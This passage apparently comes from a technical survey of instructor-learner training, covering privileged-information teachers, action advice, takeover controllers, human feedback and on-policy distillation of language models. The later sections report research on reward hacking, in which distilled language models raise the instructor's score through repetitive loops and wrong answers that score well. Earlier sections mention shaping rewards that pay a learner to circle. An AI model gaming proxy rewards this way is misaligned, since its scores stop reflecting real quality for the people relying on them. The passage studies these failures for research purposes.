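Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, change the instructor's reward instead. Their instructor maximises the expected value of

r(s, a) − KL(instructor ‖ learner),

which is the task reward minus the divergence between the two sets of action probabilities. This affects the instructor in two ways. The penalty makes it avoid situations in which the learner would act differently, and the gradient of the divergence also pulls its action probabilities directly towards the learner's.

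In the two-door example, an instructor that goes straight to the correct door has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69, from a learner that guesses. If the penalty has weight w, the instructor earns 10 − 0.69w. An instructor that reads the sign earns 9, with no penalty once the learner matches its behaviour. The instructor therefore earns more by reading the sign when w is above about 1.4. With a much smaller weight, it would still go straight to the door.

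Computing the penalty requires knowing what the learner would do at every step. When the learner works from camera images, producing an image for every step takes a lot of computation. Messikommer and colleagues therefore train another network to predict the learner's actions from the instructor's observations, and produce images for only a sample of the situations.

The simplest test was a maze in which the instructor could tell safe path from lava and the learner could not. An ordinary instructor walked through the maze, and learners trained by behavioural cloning or DAgger failed to follow it. The penalised instructor walked around the outside, giving up the small rewards available for new path cells, and its learner reached the goal in every test run.

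Two harder tests used a simulated quadrotor that avoids pillars and a robot arm that opens a drawer. In both, the instructor received exact relative positions and the learner received camera images. The last two methods in the table share network layers between instructor and learner.

| Training method | Learner's success, quadrotor | Learner's success, drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5% | 16% |
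| DAgger | 8% | 34% |
| Shared layers, no penalty | 38% | 61% |
| Shared layers and penalty | 46% | 88% |

All the instructors succeeded on more than 98% of quadrotor flights and every drawer attempt, so their own success rates did not show which would teach best. Their behaviour differed, however. The penalised quadrotor instructor turned to face the direction of flight. It did not need to do this for its own flying, but it kept the pillars in the learner's view. The arm learned to approach without hiding the drawer handle from the camera.

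The full method beats DAgger by a large margin, but how much the penalty contributes is less certain. On the quadrotor, the penalty added 8 points over three training runs, and the standard deviation without it was 11 points. Most of the improvement there came from other parts of the design. The drawer result is stronger, but the paper reports it inconsistently. Its text gives 77% for the full method, 47% for DAgger and 27% for cloning, all of which differ from its results table. The table here uses the figures from that results table.

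### Keeping the instructor within reach

Guided Policy Optimization, the method developed by Li and colleagues, trains the instructor and learner together. It repeats four steps:

1. The instructor acts with its privileged information, and the program records what happens.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the instructor's policy.
3. The learner trains to imitate the improved policy from what it can observe.
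4. The program resets the instructor's policy to match the learner's.

The variant with unequal prizes shows why the reset matters. Suppose both policies start by opening each door half the time. The left door's prize of 2 produces a larger update than the right door's prize of 1, so the instructor's probability of opening the left door might rise to 0.7 when the prize is on the left but fall only to 0.4 when it is on the right. The learner cannot tell the two cases apart, so it learns the average, 0.55. The instructor then resets to 0.55 in both cases, and the next round makes the learner even more likely to open the left door. Without the reset, the instructor would eventually open the correct door every time, and the learner's average would return to 0.5.

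Li and colleagues prove that, with an exact reset and a suitable training algorithm, the learner's policy changes as if reinforcement learning had trained it directly on its own return. The instructor therefore no longer has a separate objective. The learner still benefits from privileged information, because the instructor collects better experience and imitation gives a less noisy training signal than reward.

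Completely resetting the instructor every round can hold it back unnecessarily, so the practical versions let it stay slightly ahead of the learner. One adds a KL penalty that grows as the two policies diverge. The other stops moving the instructor's probability for an action further from the learner's once the ratio of the two leaves a set range. Both can also train the learner on reward, using the instructor's experience.

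All versions found the best policy in both door problems. Li and colleagues then tested the methods on 28 simulated robot-control tasks with joint velocities hidden and varying amounts of sensor noise. The two practical versions generally did best. Methods that used a separately trained instructor did well with only two of the seven robot types, and got worse as the noise increased.

The third-place method has no instructor. It trains the learner on reward and gives the privileged information only to the network that estimates future returns during training. This method beat the version of Guided Policy Optimization in which the learner only imitated, so the practical versions' lead on these tasks depended partly on training the learner on reward.

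The instructor can still get too far ahead of the learner. In a card game where the learner has to remember how often each value has appeared, the hardest setting required more memory than the learner had. Both practical versions of the method did worse there than reinforcement learning without an instructor. Allowing the two policies to differ more improved results in the easy setting but worsened them in the hard one.

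### Demonstrations for language-model agents

Errors also compound when a language model works on a task over many turns, because each action depends on the whole history, including the model's own earlier reasoning. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) explains that a learner can therefore end up in an unfamiliar situation even if the files it is editing look normal. The paper's remedy is to have the instructor take over an attempt that the learner began. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) adapts DAgger to the same problem, with a 30-billion-parameter model as a fixed instructor for learners of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

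*SWE-growth* uses demonstrations for software repairs that the learner never gets right, where reinforcement learning has no successful attempts to learn from. One model inserts bugs into working code, and the learner tries to repair each bug four times. If all four attempts fail, a fixed instructor makes four attempts with the same information, tools and budget. If at least two of those pass the tests, the learner trains on the actions in the successful repairs. The bug-writing model earns a reward when its bug is suitable for either imitation or reinforcement learning.

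A preliminary study covered 63 tasks. The learner failed all four attempts on 47 of them, passed all four on three and had mixed results on 13. The instructor solved 17 of the 47 at least once, and nine at least twice. The developers then briefly trained the learner by imitation and retested it on five of the tasks it had always failed. It now had mixed results on three of them.

Five tasks are too few to estimate how often this happens, and failing four times doesn't prove that a task is beyond the learner. If the learner's true success rate on a task were 20%, it would fail four times in a row 41% of the time. But bad luck probably doesn't explain all of the failures. In a separate check, the learner made four more attempts, with no training in between, at tasks it had already failed four times, and it succeeded at least once on only about 8% of them.

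In the main experiment, a 30-billion-parameter learner improved from 27.7% to 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real software issues. A comparison system that used the same instructor but did not select tasks by the gap between instructor and learner reached 29.9%. There was very little training: in the first full round, the imitation stage used 20 new demonstrations and 16 earlier examples, and the reinforcement-learning stage used nine groups of attempts. The reported averages cover three evaluation seeds, which repeat the test but not the training, so they do not show how much results would vary between training runs. Before the first round, the learner had also imitated successful repairs by another model, Kimi K3, and it reached only 30.5% without this preparation.

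A more capable instructor did not produce a better learner. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 51.2% of the benchmark and the default instructor solved 38.5%, but their learners reached 31.1% and 31.7%, a difference smaller than the variation between evaluation seeds. Another experiment used an instructor slightly weaker than the learner, which solved 192 of 688 tasks while the untrained learner solved 195. After training on the instructor's verified repairs and then on its own attempts, the learner solved 208. This gain of about 2 percentage points is not much larger than the variation between repeated tests, but it suggests that an instructor who is no better overall can still help if it solves some tasks that the learner cannot.

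## Advice and takeover while the learner acts

Demonstrations show situations the instructor reached, but the learner's mistakes soon lead it into different ones. Action advice avoids this problem because the instructor gives it in whatever situation the learner is in. The instructor suggests an action, the learner takes it, and the training algorithm treats the result like that of any other action. The instructor can also take control for a while. Either way, the learner must eventually be able to act alone, so the instructor has to decide when to help.

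### Spending a fixed budget

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, allowed the instructor only a fixed number of suggestions. They hoped that game-playing programs would eventually coach people, who have limited patience. Action advice suits that aim because the instructor and learner need to share only a set of actions, so they can learn by different methods and represent the game differently. The instructor has already mastered the task and can see what the learner does, but not how the learner decides.

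The instructor chooses its moments using action values. The value Q(s, a) is its estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s and then playing by its own policy. Torrey and Taylor define the importance of a situation as the highest action value minus the lowest:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a.

They compared four rules for spending a budget of n suggestions:

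- Early advising uses them in the first n situations the learner meets.
- Importance advising uses them only where I(s) reaches a threshold.
- Mistake correcting requires the learner to announce its intended action. The instructor steps in only if the situation is important and it would have acted differently.
- Predictive advising works the same way, except that the instructor predicts the learner's action from its moves in the previous game.

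Suppose the instructor has one suggestion left. In a calm situation, the three available actions have values of 10, 9.5 and 9, so the importance is 1. In a tense situation, the two available actions have values of 10 and −50, so the importance is 60. A learner that chooses at random loses an average of 0.5 in the calm situation and 30 in the tense one, compared with always taking the best action. The instructor should therefore use the suggestion in the tense situation. Importance advising saves it for that situation if the threshold is above 1 and no higher than 60, while early advising uses it in whichever situation comes first.

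Importance does not account for what the learner already knows. If the learner gets the tense situation right 99.5% of the time, its expected loss there is only 0.3, and advice is then slightly more valuable in the calm situation. With mistake correcting, the instructor withholds its advice until the learner announces the losing move, so the advice prevents the full loss of 60.

The formula also ignores every action between the best and the worst. Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, therefore proposed using the variance of the action values or their average distance from the mean. These measures can also fail to distinguish a state with one bad action from a state with one good action. If four actions have values of 10, 10, 10 and −50, a random choice is on average 15 worse than the best action. If the values are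 10, −50, −50 and −50, it is 45 worse. Both states have the same range (60), variance (675) and average distance from the mean (22.5).

In Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man experiments, the teacher could give up to 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. The learner trained for 1,000 games. Learners that used 16 simple features to describe the game levelled off at about 2,600 points a game, and those that used seven carefully engineered features reached about 3,800, compared with 250 for random play. Every few games, the program paused training and tested the learner without advice, so the results reflect only what it could do alone.

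When the instructor and learner both used 16 features, all four rules made learning faster. Mistake correcting and predictive advising worked best, with no significant difference between them. When both used seven features, early advising had no significant effect, but the other three rules still helped. The best schedules for these learners also spread the advice over more games, about 20 for importance advising and about 100 for mistake correcting.

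A 16-feature instructor could help a seven-feature learner, which then overtook it, but only with mistake correcting and predictive advising. When a seven-feature instructor taught a 16-feature learner, it predicted the learner's moves correctly only 61% of the time, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising.

These comparisons somewhat favour the rules that use a threshold. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of agents and reported the best, while early advising had nothing to tune. They also started the learners with low estimates of every action's value. A learner that starts with high estimates prefers actions it hasn't tried, so it is slow to repeat the ones the instructor suggested.

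### Learning when to advise

Fachantidis and colleagues had the instructor learn when to give advice. At each step, the instructor observes the learner's state, the learner's latest action and reward, and the remaining advice budget. It can then suggest its own best action or stay silent, but it can't give advice once the budget runs out.

Their algorithm, Q-Teaching, rewards each suggestion with a difference in action values. One version subtracts the value of the learner's intended action from that of the suggested action, and the other subtracts the value of the worst available action. In the earlier example, a suggestion would earn up to 60 in the tense situation and at most 1 in the calm one. The instructor gets no reward for staying silent. Fachantidis and colleagues tried adding one, but the instructor is silent far more often than it gives advice, so the rewards for silence overwhelmed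 those for advice.

They compared Q-Teaching with the rules above and with an earlier method by Zimmer and colleagues, which bases the instructor's reward on the learner's own reward. Zimmer's instructor had to watch all 1,000 of a learner's games to complete one training session. Q-Teaching needed only 18 to 42 games, mainly because its sessions can end when the budget runs out. The table shows each learner's average Pac-Man score over its 1,000 training games.

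| Method | Instructor knows the intended move | 16-feature learner | 7-feature learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmer's method | Yes | 2,145 | 3,218 |
| Q-Teaching, compared with worst action | Yes | 2,103 | 3,235 |
| Mistake correcting | Yes | 2,086 | 3,430 |
| Q-Teaching, compared with intended action | Yes | 2,062 | 3,222 |
| Q-Teaching, compared with worst action | No | 2,048 | 3,116 |
| Importance advising | No | 2,027 | 3,162 |
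| Early advising | No | 1,910 | 3,113 |
| No advice | – | 1,485 | 3,080 |

With the seven-feature learner, hand-tuned mistake correcting significantly outperformed every learned instructor, possibly because the learned instructors used up their budgets within 13 games on average, while the suggestions from mistake correcting lasted for 240. When the instructor didn't know the learner's intentions, none of the methods was significantly better for this learner than no advice.

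Q-Teaching's reward is also only a proxy for learning. It measures how much the choice of action mattered at one step, by the instructor's own estimate, not whether the learner improved afterwards. The version that compares the suggested action with the worst one gives the instructor the same reward even when the learner would have chosen the suggested action anyway.

### Agents that advise each other

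Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that the instructor has mastered the task. In their system, LeCTR, two agents learn a joint task from scratch while advising each other. Each agent has one policy for the task, another for deciding when to ask for help and a third for answering. The answering policy receives the other agent's situation and action values, along with its own agent's action values for that situation. It can suggest any of the other agent's actions or decline to answer, so it learns both what to advise and when. It may suggest an action that its own agent would not take, so that the other agent can explore.

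Training alternates between two phases. The agents first learn the task with their current advising policies, and then the advising policies are trained on a reward meant to reflect how much the advised agent learned.

Omidshafiei and colleagues show that advisers can fail to teach when their reward is the team's return while an agent follows the advice. In a simple coordination game, this return rose as the advisers trained, because they learned to name the best action every time. The task policies then did badly when tested alone, because the agents had never tried any other action and the advisers' reward did not depend on whether the agents learned.

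They then tried six rewards based on signs of learning. The table shows the final return without further advice for four of these rewards, in the coordination game and in two games where the agents must reach opposite ends of a hallway or a room.

| Advisers' reward | Coordination game | Hallway | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 2.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Rise in the team's actual return after an update | 4.16 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
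| Value gap, as in Q-Teaching | 4.52 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Fall in the learner's training loss | 3.88 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 1 if the learner's value estimate passes a threshold, otherwise 0 | 4.52 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The first reward in the table is the closest to learner improvement, but in the hallway and the room it gave worse average results than no advice. Omidshafiei and colleagues attribute this to noise, since the measured return varies with how the policies started. This reward also requires playing extra games after each piece of advice. They think the threshold reward worked best because reducing the signal to 0 or 1 filters out much of the noise. But the threshold reward depends on the learner's estimate of how well it will do, so advice that inflated this estimate could also earn the reward. The returns show that this didn't happen much in these games. However, the games are small, and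 the researchers chose the threshold reward for the final system because it scored best on them.

Under several earlier rules, instructors gave too much advice. With early advising and an expert partner as the instructor, the agents earned a return of zero in both the hallway and room tasks. In LeCTR, both agents gave advice when there was no penalty for it, but with a penalty of 0.5 per message, one agent did most of the advising and the other gave little.

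### Why the best performer may advise badly

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, found a result similar to that of the Pac-Man experiments in which weaker players made better instructors. They used a simulated robot that wipes a table. The robot has to move a cup out of the way and clean both halves with a sponge, which it can do by a short route or a long one.

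Cruz and colleagues trained 100 robots independently and chose advisers from among them. One was a specialist that nearly always took the shorter of two routes and earned an average reward of 0.11 per episode. Another, which they call a polymath, used both routes about equally and averaged slightly less than zero. Each then advised 100 new learners, offering a suggestion 25% of the time. The specialist's learners did slightly better than robots that learned alone, but the polymath's learners improved faster and reached a higher reward.

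The specialist had never visited some of the situations on the long route, so its action values there were still the random numbers with which its training had begun. When a new learner wandered into these situations, the specialist's advice was a guess. A rule like importance advising would not have helped, since a gap between two random numbers does not measure how much the choice of action matters. Cruz and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the adviser whose visits are spread most evenly across situations.

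This explanation differs from the one in the Pac-Man work, where the skilled player's advice assumed that skilled moves would follow. Both problems can affect the same instructor. The evidence favoring evenly spread experience comes from only one small task with 53 situations, and from a comparison of one specialist with one polymath.

In the same task, learners did about as well with 95% correct suggestions as with perfect advice, but at 80% they did no better than robots without an adviser. A wrong suggestion often ended the episode with a penalty, and giving advice more often didn't make up for poor quality. When the advice was unreliable, learners that ignored most suggestions did better. With perfect advice, following even a quarter of the suggestions brought a large gain.

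### Advice distillation

Some learners don't understand advice to begin with. An instruction such as "open the blue door" is useless to a learner that cannot connect it with any actions. Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022), in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, first teach the learner to follow advice and then train it to manage without. Their method has three phases:

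1. In the grounding phase, a policy that receives advice as part of its input practises easy tasks, with a reward for following the advice.
2. In the improvement phase, a coach guides this policy through a new task. A second policy then learns to imitate the resulting behaviour without seeing the advice.
3. In the evaluation phase, the second policy performs the new task alone.

A coach in a maze might give a few points to walk towards. One policy turns these points into individual moves, and a second learns to make the same moves from the maze and the goal alone. The second policy learns by cloning, so this works only if the learner can work out the right move from what it observes. A few points are easier for the coach to supply than a complete demonstration.

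Simple advice can also help teach a learner to follow more abstract advice, such as distant waypoints. Reinforcement learning was slow to connect these waypoints with actions, particularly for a simulated four-legged robot. Watkins and colleagues instead guided the robot with advice it already understood, recorded its actions and trained a new policy to produce the same actions when given the waypoints.

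In a two-dimensional maze, the best form of advice needed about an eighth as many units of supervision as demonstrations did, and less than a twentieth as many as reinforcement learning with frequent rewards. These figures include the supervision used in the grounding phase, which was offset by the savings after four new mazes. But a single action, a waypoint and a reward each count as one unit, although they take a human coach different amounts of effort. In a small test with human coaches on a different task, half an hour of advice produced a slightly lower average success rate than half an hour of demonstrations.

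The final policy can also inherit the first policy's misunderstandings. In two of the four-legged robot's mazes, advice distillation learned much sooner than reinforcement learning but then stopped improving, while reinforcement learning became nearly perfect after a million units of supervision. Advice distillation therefore makes most sense when supervision is scarce and there are many tasks to learn.

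### Taking control

Advice leaves the learner free to make a disastrous move. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, describe an instructor that prevents disasters by moving the learner back to safety. They compare it to an adult helping a child learn to ride a bicycle. The adult, who need not know how to ride, might fit training wheels at first and later run alongside, ready to catch the child.

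In one approach, the instructor has a library of reset controllers. Each controller has a set of trigger states and a rule for where to put the learner when it enters one. If the trigger states surround every dangerous state, a controller will always reset the learner before it reaches danger. The instructor doesn't need a policy for the task, a model of the environment or access to the learner's reward, but the designers of the controllers need some local knowledge of where the danger is and how to escape it.

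The instructor learns which controller to use at each stage. It periodically measures the learner's return and how often the learner needs rescuing, then moves to the next controller when the return is high enough and rescues are rare enough. The instructor's reward is the learner's performance at the end of training. After each learner finishes, an optimisation program adjusts the order of the controllers and the thresholds for switching, and the instructor tries the new version on another learner.

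Turchetta and colleagues tested this on Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The Narrow controller keeps the craft within a tight funnel above the pad, while the Wide controller lets it stray further. The best schedule used Narrow first and Wide later.

| Training | Successful landings in tests | Failures in tests | Average failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned schedule | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
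| Narrow only | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide only | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| No rescues | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |

The learned schedule lowered success by less than two percentage points and avoided nearly all the training failures. It also worked with learners that had noisier sensors or a smaller network, so an instructor trained with one kind of learner can sometimes help another. Training the instructor requires training a series of learners from start to finish. This would be expensive with physical robots, though every learner would have the same protection from harm.

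A takeover instructor can also supply the actions itself. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, presented at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations, addresses instructors that aren't very good at the task. The instructor takes over when its value estimates indicate that the learner's action would lead to a much worse outcome. This is similar to mistake correcting, except that the instructor acts rather than advises and has no fixed budget. Taking over whenever the two disagree would hold the learner to the instructor's own standard. Under this method, the learner can continue with a different but equally promising action, and learners in these experiments outperformed their instructors.

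The instructor in Turchetta and colleagues' system needs even less skill, but someone must first build a library of reliable resets that return the learner to safety. An imperfect instructor that acts for the learner doesn't need these resets, but its value estimates must be good enough for it to recognise a serious mistake.

*PIVOT* (October 2026) intervenes in a similar way with language models, correcting a model's reasoning partway through, as the expert corrections described earlier do for attempts at software tasks. The correction changes the text from which the rest of the answer follows, whereas a reset controller changes the learner's position in the world.

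### Dependence and unfamiliar situations

A learner can come to rely on being rescued. In Turchetta and colleagues' system, a rescue doesn't directly reduce the task's reward, so a learner trained only to maximize that reward could use rescues whenever they were useful. They therefore cap the learner's average number of rescues per episode. If the learner exceeds the cap, the training algorithm increases a penalty for each rescue until the average falls.

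The cap also provides a safety guarantee. Without the instructor, the learner can fail only where the instructor used to rescue it or had been unable to save it. If the limits on rescues and failures add up to no more than the number of failures allowed in the real task, a learner that stays within both limits will also be safe alone. For example, a learner with at most 0.06 rescues and 0.04 failures per episode would fail at most 0.1 times per episode alone. However, training doesn't ensure that every learner meets these limits, and the lander still failed in about a tenth of its tests.

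How an instructor resets the learner also affects how well it learns. In another experiment, the learner had to cross slippery ice without falling into a lake. A soft reset put it back where it had been one step earlier, and a hard reset sent it back to the start. Learners given only soft resets found the goal but stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes that would be final in the real task. Those given only hard resets didn't explore enough to reach the goal. The instructor learned to start with soft resets and then switch to hard ones, which make practice more like the real task.

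Rescue also limits what the learner learns, even if the learner never exploits it. The Narrow controller kept the lander out of large parts of the space, so the lander never learned what to do there. The lander trained with this controller had the fewest failures in training and the most in tests. Switching later to the Wide controller exposed the learner to more of the situations it would meet alone, but slightly increased training failures. Fewer failures during training are therefore not evidence that the learner will be safe without the instructor.

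Advice creates an equivalent problem, because a coached learner sees only the situations that good coaching leads to. Watkins and colleagues address this by having the learner act without advice and the coach annotate the attempt afterwards. The advice-following policy then converts the annotations into the action the learner should have taken at each step, and the learner trains on those actions. This is DAgger, except that the coach provides waypoints or subgoals instead of individual actions. The method worked at least as well as live coaching in the two maze environments but worse in a grid world with doors and objects. It also requires letting the learner make its own mistakes, which is acceptable in a simulated maze but not where a reset controller is needed to prevent a crash.

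## Scoring the learner's own behaviour

Instead of giving advice before the learner acts, an instructor can score the action afterwards. The instructor then only has to recognise good behaviour, which is often easier than producing it. The learner still chooses its own actions, so the scores apply to situations it reaches by itself. However, it gets less information, because a score doesn't indicate what would have been better, as a written comment could.

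Najar and Chetouani describe scores from −1 to 1, verdicts of correct or wrong, and rankings of whole recorded attempts. People have given such feedback by pressing buttons, by speaking, and through electrodes that record brain activity. Whatever the method, the learner needs a rule for using the feedback.

### Praise as a reward or as a verdict

Suppose a robot makes a move and its instructor presses a button worth +1. The learner can add the +1 to the task reward and try to maximise the discounted total, so it also comes to value the earlier moves that led to the +1. Alternatively, it can treat the +1 as a rating of that one move, choosing the highest-rated move in each situation and ignoring any feedback that might follow later. Dorigo and Colombetti did this in 1994 by setting the discount factor to zero.

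TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, takes the second view. The learner trains a model to predict the score a person would give each action in each situation, then picks the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone later compared eight ways of combining these predictions with the task's own reward. In one, the learner's reward is the task's reward plus the predicted score times a weight, which shrinks over time so that the task's reward eventually outweighs the predicted score.

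In COACH (MacGlashan et al., 2017), a score shows how much better an action was than the learner's usual behaviour in that situation, a quantity known in reinforcement learning as the advantage. The instructor can therefore stop praising a move once the learner makes it reliably, whereas a TAMER learner could take fading praise as a sign that the move had become worse.

Experiments by Ho and colleagues suggest that people mean their feedback as a judgement of the learner's actions. In 2015 they asked people to train a virtual animal with rewards and punishments. The feedback made more sense for a learner that treats it as an evaluation of each action than for one that tries to collect as much reward as possible.

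### Praise that pays for going in circles

The difference matters when an instructor rewards progress. For example, a learner starts at square A in a corridor of three squares, A, B and the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. To speed up learning, the instructor gives +1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step back.

A learner that walks straight to the goal collects 1 for the first step and 1 + 3 for the second, for a discounted return of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. A learner that walks back and forth between A and B forever collects 1 on every other step, for a discounted return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26. A learner that treats praise as reward therefore does best by never finishing. If it instead treats praise as a judgement of each step, it walks to the goal, because the forward step has the higher score on both squares.

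Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999, keeps praise as a reward but charges for stepping back. The designer gives each situation s a potential Φ(s), an estimate of how promising it is, and pays the learner an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. In the corridor, let the potential be minus the number of steps left, which is −2 at A, −1 at B and 0 at the goal. The step from A to B then pays 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, the step back costs 0.8, and the step from B to the goal pays 1.

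Along any route, the discounted sum adds and subtracts each intermediate potential once, so they cancel, and only γ^TΦ(last) − Φ(first) remains after T steps. The goal's potential is zero, and on an endless walk γ^T shrinks to zero, so the extra reward is exactly 2 for both routes from A.

| What the learner is paid | Straight to the goal | Back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 2.70 | 0 |
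| Goal, plus 1 for each forward step | 4.60 | 5.26 |
| Goal, plus potential-based extra | 4.70 | 2.00 |

Going straight now leads by 2.70, the same margin as with no praise, so the extra reward can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. This requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends. If a program cuts episodes off after a fixed number of steps, part of the last potential is not cancelled, and the learner can gain by being in a high-potential state when time runs out. The same cancellation explains why Lewandowski and colleagues' progress term gave an instructor no net reward for letting its learner forget and relearn.

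### A score for every token

A person can press a button only so often. A language model can score every token another model writes, because it already computes a probability for each possible next token. In on-policy distillation, each token that the learner writes earns

log p(instructor) − log p(learner),

where each p is the probability that model gives the token after the text so far.

Suppose the learner gave a token a probability of 0.3. If the instructor gives it 0.6, the score is log 0.6 − log 0.3 = +0.69, and the update makes the token more probable. If the instructor gives it 0.05, the score is −1.79, and the update makes it less probable.

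The score's average over what the learner writes is the negative of the reverse KL divergence between the two models. For example, if the learner gives the only two possible tokens probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the instructor gives them 0.6 and 0.4, their scores are +0.69 and −0.56. The average, weighted by how often the learner writes each token, is −0.18. This average is never above zero, and it is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities.

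In the common version of the method, a token's score affects only that token, so it is a verdict in the sense above. This version does not penalise a token for a problem it causes twenty tokens later. Song and Zheng contrast this with MiniLLM, an earlier method whose objective includes a token's effect on the text that follows.

The instructor usually receives no reward while it teaches. Its probabilities serve as the learner's reward, and they come from its earlier training, which typically rewarded it for predicting text and solving problems. They also reflect anything else the instructor learned in that training, including traits that nobody meant to pass on.

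### Where the method stands in 2026

On-policy distillation has become a standard stage in training large open-weight models. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. Song and Zheng describe three main uses: transferring a large model's abilities to a smaller one, merging several specialist models into one, and teaching a model to do unaided what it could first do only with extra material in its prompt. The method also provides a training signal when every attempt at a problem fails.

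A stronger instructor does not always produce a better learner. Song and Zheng report a study by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which, for a learner of fixed size and training budget, stronger instructors improved the learner up to a point, beyond which they made it worse. A larger training budget changed which instructor was best. The study used distillation on ordinary text rather than the learner's own writing, so the turning point may be different for on-policy distillation.

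Another open question is whether the scores give the learner new abilities. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter learner on mathematics with JustRL, an instructor of the same size. On three years of problems from AIME, an American competition, the learner's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the instructor's 39.3%. But its lead over the original learner shrank as both got more attempts at each problem. After up to 1,024 attempts and a manual check of the answers, the trained learner had solved no problem that the original had not. The original learner had solved 73 problems at least once, and the trained one had solved 65.

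Cui and colleagues conclude that the scores make the learner answer correctly more often but don't expand the set of problems it can solve. Their evidence fits this, and a second instructor gave the same pattern. However, both instructors were trained with reinforcement learning from the same model used as the learner, so they may have had few abilities the learner lacked.

### What one token's score leaves out

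A score of −1.79 makes the learner less likely to write a token, but doesn't specify what to write instead. Song and Zheng explain that the update raises the other tokens' raw scores in proportion to the probabilities the learner already gives them. A good alternative with a probability near zero therefore gains almost nothing.

Yu and colleagues found that, among tokens the instructor favoured and the learner neglected, the learner's median probability was about 0.0002. With four answers to each problem, a token with that probability has less than a one in a thousand chance of appearing at the right place in any of them.

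The score falls towards minus infinity as the instructor's probability for a token approaches zero, so a few such tokens can dominate an update. In Yu and colleagues' training runs, the 1% of tokens with the lowest scores supplied nearly half of the total gradient.

Comparing the two models' full sets of probabilities gives the learner feedback on every possible next token, not just the one it wrote. Afsharrad, Abedsoltan and colleagues (2026) tried both this and scoring only the written token in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, using models that write a car's planned path as a list of coordinates. If the next digit could reasonably be 3 or 4 but not 9, the full comparison shows this, while a score for a written 3 gives no information about 4 or 9. The instructor had 8 billion parameters and the learners had 1.7 billion.

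| Model | Average distance from the real path | Planned paths that collide |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 0.355 m | 0.101% |
| Learner, full comparison | 0.373 m | 0.138% |
| Learner, written token only | 0.579 m | 0.363% |

The large gap overstates the benefit of the full comparison. Half of that learner's training sequences were correct answers from the data set, while the other learner trained only on its own outputs. The two methods also used different measures of divergence.

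### When agreement stops meaning quality

The score measures how closely the learner agrees with the instructor, so the learner can raise it without answering better. Yu and colleagues found that learners did this by repeating themselves. One learner wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times while solving a mathematics problem. On a fixed set of problems, the share of answers containing such repetition rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after.

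Repetition escapes correction because the instructor's probabilities depend on the text the learner has already written. A language model gives a high probability to repeating a sentence that has already appeared many times. When Yu and colleagues put sixteen repetitions into the text, the divergence between the instructor and the learner fell 63-fold. When they had the instructor continue the learners' loops by always choosing its most probable token, it kept the loop going in 93% of cases. In such a loop, both models give the next token a probability near 1, so its score is near zero and training doesn't correct it.

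This explains why a learner stays in a loop, but it explains less well why the learner enters more loops, since a score near zero doesn't reinforce a token either. Yu and colleagues only conjecture that the increase comes from how the update interacts with the instructor's changing predictions.

Cui and colleagues examined the scores that the instructor gave before training began and found a possible source of the growth. They used Qwen3-4B as the instructor and a smaller model from the same family, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, as the learner. When they ranked the untrained learner's answers by average score per token, the highest-scoring tenth were unusually long and repetitive, and almost never correct. With the JustRL instructor, the highest-scoring answers were shorter and more often correct. In each case, training then made answers like the highest-scoring ones more common. The table shows the result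 with Qwen3-4B on the AIME problems.

| Model | Answers that hit the length limit | Severely repetitive answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 2.1% | 0% | 19.6% |
| Learner before training | 4.1% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Learner after training | 99.4% | 38.0% | 5.4% |

The instructor almost never writes this way, so inspecting its answers would not have revealed the problem. The usual warning signs were also missing, since the training loss fell as smoothly as in the successful run and accuracy rose. Cui and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the learner increasingly favoured what the instructor scored highly while its own writing got worse.

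Scores can also favour wrong answers that look ordinary. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, had learners write sixteen answers to each problem and checked how often a wrong answer got a better total score than a correct one. With instructors from the Qwen3 family, this happened on 35% to 39% of mathematics problems and on 60% to 66% of problems from SuperGPQA, a broad test of specialist knowledge, where choosing at random would have done better. With Gemma instructors the figures were 22% to 27% and about 38%. A larger instructor did not reliably help. Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters lowered the Qwen3 figure slightly in mathematics but raised it from 60% to 66% on SuperGPQA.

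Part of this may be an effect of length. Zhan and colleagues sum the token scores in each answer, and because the average score is negative, a short wrong answer can beat a long correct one. Cui and colleagues average the scores instead. This removes the penalty for length, but a long, repetitive answer whose tokens score near zero can then rank highest.

### Two meanings of "teacher hacking"

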